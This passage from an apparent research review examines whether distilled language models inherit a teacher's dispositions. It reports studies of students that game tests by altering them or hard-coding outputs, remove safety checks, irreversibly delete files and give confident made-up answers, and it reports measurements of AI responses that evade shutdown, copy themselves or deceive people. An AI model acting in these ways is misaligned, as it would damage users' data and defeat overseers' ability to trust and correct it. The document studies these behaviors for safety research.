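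The two-door example fails this test because the prize's location influences both the teacher's choice and the outcome, and the student sees nothing that blocks this connection. Zhang and colleagues give a similar example from driving, in which a student learns from drone videos of traffic. The drivers responded to the tail lights of the car in front, which the videos don't show. In a simplified version where the drivers always act correctly, a student that perfectly copies their action frequencies is right only half the time.

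The test also shows that giving a student more information can make it worse. In a version of the driving example, the tail light affects the outcome only through the driver's action, so the student can safely copy the driver using the speed of the car in front. Suppose the student also sees whether a car to the left is braking. That car responds to the tail light and to the weather, and the weather affects the outcome too. If the left car brakes when the tail light is off, bad weather becomes more likely, so using the braking as an input creates a misleading connection between the driver's action and the weather. In a simulation, the student that used only the front car's speed matched the drivers' outcomes almost exactly, with a difference of 0.002, while the student that used both inputs had a difference of 0.29.

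The condition applies to a single decision and to every environment that fits the diagram, so a student that fails it may still succeed in a particular environment. The student may also do well over many decisions, because it can learn the hidden fact along the way, as the slot-machine players did when they treated their own choices correctly.

### Language models that have seen the answer

Some recent methods for training language models deliberately create a teacher with hidden knowledge. In on-policy self-distillation, one copy of a model tries to solve a problem, and a second copy, which has seen the solution, gives its own probabilities for each next token in that attempt. Training moves the first copy's probabilities toward the second's. The student therefore learns from feedback on its own actions, but the teacher never has to work out the solution itself.

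Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, measured how seeing the solution changes a teacher's answers. On 100 math problems, a 7-billion-parameter model used words such as "wait" and "maybe" about 183 times per answer without the solution and about 9 times with it. The researchers then trained the model to copy 800 of its own correct answers. Its score on the 2024 AIME, a math competition, fell only from 54.8% to 51.0% when those answers had been written without the solution, but fell to 20.2% when they had been written with it.

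Every answer in both sets was correct, so the student had no wrong answers to copy. But a teacher that has the solution doesn't need to question or check its work, just as the teacher who knows where the prize is doesn't need the keyhole. Training on the student's own attempts didn't solve this. Self-distillation from a teacher that had the full solution lowered the same model's AIME performance by about 40%.

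Hossain, Kousar and Tourni (2026), in *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning*, give a formula for the part of the loss that such a student can never remove. Let A be the teacher's next token, R its hidden information and Z everything the student sees. The best student averages the teacher's predictions over the possible values of R, and its remaining loss compared with the teacher is

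$$I(A; R \mid Z)$$

This is the mutual information between the teacher's action and its hidden knowledge, which measures how much you can learn about one from the other. For the two doors it is ln 2, or about 0.69, which is the loss from assigning the correct door a probability of 50%.

The teacher's advantage was mostly limited to attempts that had failed. Hossain and colleagues cut off a small model's attempts partway and let it continue, with or without the solution in view. Seeing the solution raised its accuracy from 37% to 77% on attempts that had originally failed, but only from 95% to 99% on those that had succeeded. The researchers therefore trained only on attempts that had reached the right answer, and usually showed the teacher another of the model's attempts instead of the solution. This improved scores by 3.2 to 3.8 points across three model sizes, while the gain from the usual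 method shrank from 3.05 points for the smallest model to 0.14 for the largest.

Those gains are modest, and *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026) cautions that a single AIME question is worth more than three points. The fall from 54.8% to 20.2% is much harder to attribute to chance. The review draws on robotics for the rule that hidden information is safe if the student can reconstruct it from what it will see when it acts. A car with a camera can learn from a teacher that knows the exact position of every other car, because most of those positions are visible in the image. But a student solving a new math problem can't see the solution in the question.

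A stronger teacher doesn't necessarily help. In *Privileged Teachers Were Never About Teaching Knowledge* (2026), a larger model taught a smaller one, and the student did worse when the teacher had the solution than when the teacher had only the problem.

Some evidence also suggests that language models follow past actions regardless of how they turned out. Schmied and colleagues gave models a history of slot-machine plays in which one action appeared repeatedly. A 2-billion-parameter model chose the most frequent action 96% of the time, even when its rewards were low, while a 27-billion-parameter model did so 14% of the time. The researchers suspect that this tendency comes from training on text. The result fits the idea of a delusion, since people who keep doing something usually have a reason, and a model trained on their text could treat repetition as evidence that an action is good.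 But a simple tendency to repeat common words would produce the same result.

Training the small model with rewards for its own choices cut the habit from 70% to 35% in histories with few repetitions, though the habit remained stronger in longer ones. Rewards also preserved the expressions of uncertainty that informed teachers suppress. When Kim and colleagues trained their 7-billion-parameter model with rewards for correct answers instead of feedback from a copy that had seen the solution, it expressed uncertainty slightly more often than before training, and its AIME score rose from 54.7% to 56.0%.

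## Whether goals and dispositions pass to distilled language models

Developers often train a smaller language model on text that a larger one has written, a method called distillation. In its simplest form, distillation is behavioral cloning. The developers want the student to acquire the teacher's skill, but it may also acquire the teacher's preferences or goals.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues argue in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) that goals pass to imitators. People are agents, so a model that learns to continue human text learns to imitate agents. It should pick up the full range of human goals, including self-preservation and the pursuit of power, without reward training. If the text so far suggests a person with a particular goal, the model writes what that person would write to achieve it, even if the prompt never mentions the goal.

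One worry about reward training is that it could produce a planner that adopts survival and acquiring resources as instrumental goals. An imitator could behave the same way without working out that survival is useful, because it copies people who want to live. If so, how hard it tries to survive should depend on whom it is imitating, while a planner should try to survive whenever that helps with its task.

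Cohen also co-wrote the argument that imitating humans is probably existentially safe. The two positions are partly compatible, since few people who want to live would wipe out humanity. But Bengio and colleagues consider even ordinary human self-preservation dangerous in a model that can run as many copies and quickly share information between them.

Human text comes from so many people that it is hard to trace one goal from a writer to a model. Researchers have instead given a teacher model a known disposition and looked for it in the student. A student that deletes a file when it could have archived it has shown only a preference. To test whether it pursues deletion as a goal, an experimenter could block the delete command and see whether the student looks for another way to delete the file. Most experiments so far have measured preferences or habits rather than this kind of persistence.

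### Science answers from two kinds of teacher

In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) trained two opposed teachers from Qwen3-32B on 22 unfinished first-person statements. One teacher learned a harm-avoiding ending to each statement, and the other learned a harm-accepting ending. In one statement, the model's assigned metric conflicts with the better outcome, and the model can either flag the problem or follow the metric and report success. A control teacher learned 22 formatting choices, such as whether to use meters or feet. They repeated all this with Mistral-Small-3.2-24B.

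In ManagerBench, a model has to choose between advancing its objective at a stated risk to people and giving up some progress to avoid the risk. The original Qwen3-32B avoided harm in 50.6% of these scenarios, the control in 48.6%, the harm-avoiding teacher in 56.3%, and the harm-accepting teacher in 24.9%.

The teachers then answered thousands of science and math questions. Tang and Yen kept only correct answers, and only to questions that all versions of a teacher had answered correctly at least once. The data contained no harmful requests and no refusals. They fine-tuned three smaller models on these answers, then ran ManagerBench again. The table shows how often each student avoided harm.

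| Teacher model | Student | Before distillation | Harm-accepting teacher | Original teacher | Harm-avoiding teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Qwen2.5-7B | 35.3% | 31.0% | 45.6% | 58.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | Ministral-8B | 14.0% | 18.9% | 25.1% | 34.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | Granite-4.1-8B | 24.1% | 28.1% | 44.7% | 51.5% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | Qwen2.5-7B | 35.3% | 30.8% | 26.6% | 44.3% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | Ministral-8B | 14.0% | 10.4% | 11.3% | 16.4% |
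| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | Granite-4.1-8B | 24.1% | 30.3% | 31.0% | 30.7% |

With the Qwen teachers, all three students fell in the expected order. The two opposed versions of the Qwen2.5-7B student differed by 27.7 points, and by 18.7 and 23.2 points when the researchers retrained the students with different random seeds. The Mistral teachers had less effect, and almost none on Granite.

Two of the three students of the harm-accepting Qwen teacher avoided harm more often after distillation than before, though they improved much less than the students of the original teacher. Learning from any version of Qwen3-32B seems to have made these two students more likely to avoid harm.

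To find what carried the effect, Tang and Yen gave both Qwen teachers the same partial answers and compared their next tokens. The tokens differed at only about 2% of positions, often on ordinary words such as "how" or "rather". Leaving those positions out of the loss cut the gap from 23.5 to 9.5 points for Granite and from 27.7 to 19.6 for Qwen2.5-7B. Leaving out the same number of random positions hardly changed the gap. The gap also remained when another model paraphrased all the answers.

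The result is easier to understand if we think of the student as treating each answer as weak evidence about its author. Suppose, for illustration, that a harm-accepting writer is 1% more likely than a harm-avoiding one to give each answer. One answer is almost no evidence, but a thousand of them multiply the odds that the author is harm-accepting by about 21,000.

ManagerBench measures a preference between two offered options, and part of the shift may be general caution. Even when only property was at risk, the Qwen2.5-7B student of the harm-avoiding teacher took the practical option less often (85.4% of the time) than the student of the harm-accepting teacher (95.3%). The choice of teacher also made no consistent difference on two tests of whether a model complies with harmful requests.

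Another of their tests, PropensityBench, comes closer to measuring goal pursuit. It gives an agent a proper tool that keeps failing and a harmful alternative, and gradually increases the pressure to finish. When the harmful tool's name made the harm obvious, Qwen2.5-7B and Granite students of the harm-accepting teacher chose it more often than students of the harm-avoiding teacher. But the name had a large effect on the students' choices, even though the tool's description always stated the harm. If the students had been choosing tools for their consequences, the name should have mattered less.

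### Preferences hidden in numbers

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a student can pick up a teacher's preference from unrelated data, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) used much the same design in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. They told a teacher that it loved cats and asked it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discarded any answer containing anything except numbers and separators, trained a student on 10,000 of the remaining answers, and then asked the student for its favorite animal. Students in such experiments sometimes name the teacher's favorite much more often than they did before training.

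The original effect was reliable mainly when teacher and student started from the same model. This counts against the idea that the student infers what kind of author wrote the data, because a different model should be able to make the same inference. Training on the numbers may instead work through accidental links within one model, where changing the weights to favor certain digits also changes how often the model names cats. The science answers did affect students from other model families, and the Mistral teachers affected Ministral-8B, from the same developer, less than they affected Qwen2.5-7B. The effects of the numbers and the science answers may therefore have different causes.

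Nief and colleagues found that the number effect was fragile. It appeared when they used LoRA, a training method that leaves the original weights unchanged and learns a small set of adjustments to them. The effect was strongest at intermediate sizes of adjustment and disappeared when they trained all the weights.

The effect also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction at the top of a conversation. The original student model named wolves 8.9% of the time. One student trained on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher did so 50.4% of the time, but only when the prompt introduced the model as Qwen, as it had during training. The rate was 19.9% when the prompt introduced it as ChatGPT and 12.9% when the prompt was empty. For cats and eagles, switching off the learned adjustments at just the word "Qwen" removed most of the effect. This looks more like a learned response to a cue than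 a preference.

The preference may also change during transfer. In one experiment in *The Balloon Effect* (2026), students of a teacher that favored ravens became more likely to choose snails and slightly less likely to choose ravens. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students often gain a trait related to the teacher's. As with the science answers, a small part of the data produced most of the effect. In *The Balloon Effect*, students trained on only the 12% of tokens that the researchers had marked as informative acquired the preference about as strongly as students trained on all the data. Training on the other 88% produced only 14% of the usual effect.

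### A habit of deleting things

In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) trained a teacher on 150 tasks where deleting a file or account was the right response. The teacher then wrote 400 plans for harmless jobs, such as reading files and listing directories. The researchers discarded every plan that used a word like "delete", "remove" or "wipe" and trained a student on the rest.

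The test used 100 ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, in which the student could either destroy something or take a milder step. An 8-billion-parameter student chose destruction first in 35.5% of trials, compared with 1.2% for the same model before training. The figure varied from 8.8% to 59.8% between training runs. Average rates also rose when the teacher was a Llama model and the student a Qwen model, so the effect doesn't require the two to start from the same base model.

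In those trials the student committed to a plan in one turn. Part of the increase came from distillation itself, because it also appeared in students of a control teacher that had learned the same 150 tasks with every destructive tool replaced by a reversible one. When agents could look around before acting, the increase disappeared in the control teacher's students but not in the deletion-prone teacher's student. That student irreversibly destroyed something in 33.9% of its episodes, compared with 6.4% for the untrained model.

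The filter may have helped pass the habit on. It kept between 64 and 245 of the teacher's 400 plans, depending on the run, but at least 397 of the controls'. The remaining plans were therefore an unusual selection, even though each looked harmless. Dang and colleagues warn that checking examples one at a time can miss this kind of pattern.

This habit is dangerous whether or not a goal is behind it. The multi-turn test shows that it persists when the student gets real feedback, but a student with no such goal could get the same score by using a delete tool whenever one seems to fit. None of these tests showed whether a student would work around an obstacle to destroy something.

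### Bad code and bad characters

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on code with security holes and found that it sometimes gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, which they called emergent misalignment. A version trained on secure code did not give such answers. The model trained on insecure code gave malicious answers about 20% of the time on eight questions chosen afterward for their interesting answers, and 6% of the time on 48 questions fixed in advance.

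*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models, using 240 unfinished sentences. One was about what the speaker would do after a betrayal. DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code wrote that it would end the friendship, while the version trained on insecure code described a killing. GPT-4o became misaligned again, but only 2 of the 12 open models became misaligned in both training runs, and those two each had more than 200 billion parameters.

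The misalignment also came late. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the insecure-coding task after 8 of 40 training steps and showed no broader misalignment until later. In five of the seven runs that produced misalignment, stopping early could have avoided it while keeping at least 90% of the coding skill. So a student can copy this teacher's behavior closely without becoming broadly misaligned.

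Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked inside GPT-4o for the cause of emergent misalignment. They first used the original model's pretraining text to find about two million internal features, then checked which of these became more active after training on bad advice or insecure code. The most influential feature responds, in ordinary text, to quotes from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better.

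Their explanation, which is close to the persona selection model, is that training on bad answers strengthens a bad character the model learned in pretraining, and that this character also behaves badly in other contexts. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) also argues that the training uses a persona subspace already present in the model.

Wang and colleagues found further support using reinforcement learning. When they rewarded o3-mini, a reasoning model, for bad answers in a few areas, it became broadly misaligned too. A reward carries far less information about how to be malicious than thousands of written examples do, so most of that information must already have been in the model.

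If this is right, a pretrained student that acts on a goal after distillation need not have learned the goal from the teacher's outputs. Unlike a chess network trained from scratch, it would already have had a model of people who pursue such goals, and distillation would have made it more likely to act like one of them. This fits Bengio and colleagues' claim that context or fine-tuning can lead a language model to imitate a particular kind of person.

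The measurements are less solid than the early results suggested. Wang and colleagues restored good behavior with fewer than 200 examples of secure code. This may be weaker evidence that the change is shallow than it seems, because *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that much of the fast recovery in its own experiments came from differences in the length of the training answers. After the researchers evened out the lengths, models could switch repeatedly between good and bad behavior. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, compared 8 models and 13 datasets and found that models with similar overall rates of misalignment can misbehave in very different ways. They also warn that common tests can count a loss of ability as misalignment.

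Nearly all of these tests grade single answers. An answer about seizing power if the model ruled the world reflects either a preference or an imitation of a villain, but producing it doesn't require the model to carry out a plan.

### Copying a student who cheats

Training a student on records of cheating tests more directly whether it learns to seek reward. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming answers that gamed their tests, for instance by altering the tests or hard-coding the expected outputs. The student never received a reward. If it had inferred that the teacher wanted a high score by any means, it should have cheated in other settings where cheating would raise its score.

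When a coding task gave the student model an incentive to game the tests, it did so more than a control model trained on honest answers. It scored 0% on the main misalignment test, which looks for malicious or illegal advice. But it was more likely to remove safety checks to improve a measure it had been told to optimize. It also more often gave confident answers to questions that required a tool it lacked or concerned events after its training data ended.

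Removing the checks is consistent with a student that pursues a high score. The made-up answers are less consistent with this, because nothing in those questions rewarded them, though a student that had learned to please a grader might still have guessed. A simpler explanation is that the student learned to act like someone who fakes success. Wang and colleagues found some support for this when they strengthened a feature inside the model that responds to characters who lie, which increased all three kinds of behavior.

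They also tested a model from the o3-mini family that had learned to cheat from rewards, and it showed two of the three increases. Cheating learned by imitation therefore generalized at least as widely as cheating learned from rewards, but the two started from different models, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of imitation. Schreiber and Goldstein cite another 2025 study, by Taylor and colleagues, in which training on reward hacking caused broader misalignment even without harmful content in the training data. That effect was weak or absent in two smaller Qwen models.

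### The same way of working

Students can also copy how a teacher works. Oderinwale (2026), in *Agent trajectories as programs*, compared the records of ten coding agents working on a standard set of software repairs. One was SWE-agent-LM-32B, a student trained to copy the steps of Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

The comparison starts by counting how often each agent uses each type of action. It then measures how far apart two agents are with the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

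$$\text{JSD}(p, q) = H\!\left(\frac{p+q}{2}\right) - \frac{H(p) + H(q)}{2}$$

Here *p* and *q* are the two agents' action frequencies, and H is entropy, which measures how varied the actions are. The result is 0 if the frequencies are identical and 1 if the agents have no actions in common. It was 0.25 for the student and its teacher. It averaged 0.52 for different generations of the same model family and was 0.53 for one model running in two software frameworks.

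The student even shared its teacher's most distinctive habit, running a test right after creating a file, though less strongly. Its actions were also less varied than the teacher's. But the ten agents did not include the student's starting model, Qwen2.5-32B, so we can't tell how much of the resemblance came from copying the teacher.

This is a measure of style. A student can create a file and test it as its teacher does without caring whether the repair works. The student's successful runs shared 20.4% of the teacher's patterns of tool use, and its failed runs shared 19.3%. Oderinwale suggests that closer mimicry might help the student succeed, but this difference is very small.

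### Imitation compared with reward

Bengio and colleagues expect imitation and reward training each to produce self-preservation, but they don't say which would produce more. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) compared the two within one model family, OLMo-3, whose developers released versions from each stage of training. The first stage tested was supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers. The second was training on pairs of better and worse answers, and the third was reinforcement learning that rewards answers a program can check, as in math and coding.

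Researchers gave 16 versions of the 7-billion-parameter model the same 76 tasks. Another language model judged whether each response showed behavior such as evading shutdown, copying itself or deceiving people.

| Stage of training | Responses judged to show such behavior |
|---|---|
| After copying example answers | 25.0% |
| After training on pairs of answers | 38.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46.1% |
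| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 22.4% |
| Final model | 11.8% |

The imitation-trained model produced these responses on 19 of the 76 tasks before any reinforcement learning in this pipeline. Bengio and colleagues would predict this, though the answers it copied may have come from reward-trained models. Some of the tasks also invite such responses. In one, an AI system has to handle climate skeptics at a conference, and the prompt includes a question about steps that people might not notice.

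The final model produced fewer of these responses than the imitation-trained one. In a larger, 32-billion-parameter model, the rate also fell, from 35.5% to 22.4%. This is evidence against the simple view that imitation is safe and reward training adds the dangerous goals. But a reward for correct math gives a model almost no reason to gather resources or avoid shutdown. The argument that reward training adds such goals is strongest for long real-world tasks, where doing either would help.

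The early peak is the least certain part of the result. A second judge agreed with the first on only 55% of the responses from step 200, compared with 88% for the final model. The team also cut off every response at 1,024 tokens, so if later versions produced longer reasoning, some responses may have ended before a plan appeared.

Alparslan and colleagues point out that the benchmark detects this kind of reasoning in a model's output but can't establish that the model has a matching internal goal. Reward training may have removed the goal or only made the model less likely to write about it. The two models also aren't independent, because the reward-trained model was made by further training the imitation-trained one. A fairer comparison would start with two copies of one pretrained model, then train one to imitate a capable agent and the other by reward until both did equally well on the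 same long tasks. Researchers could then introduce a shutdown or a blocked tool as an obstacle and see which model tried to get around it.
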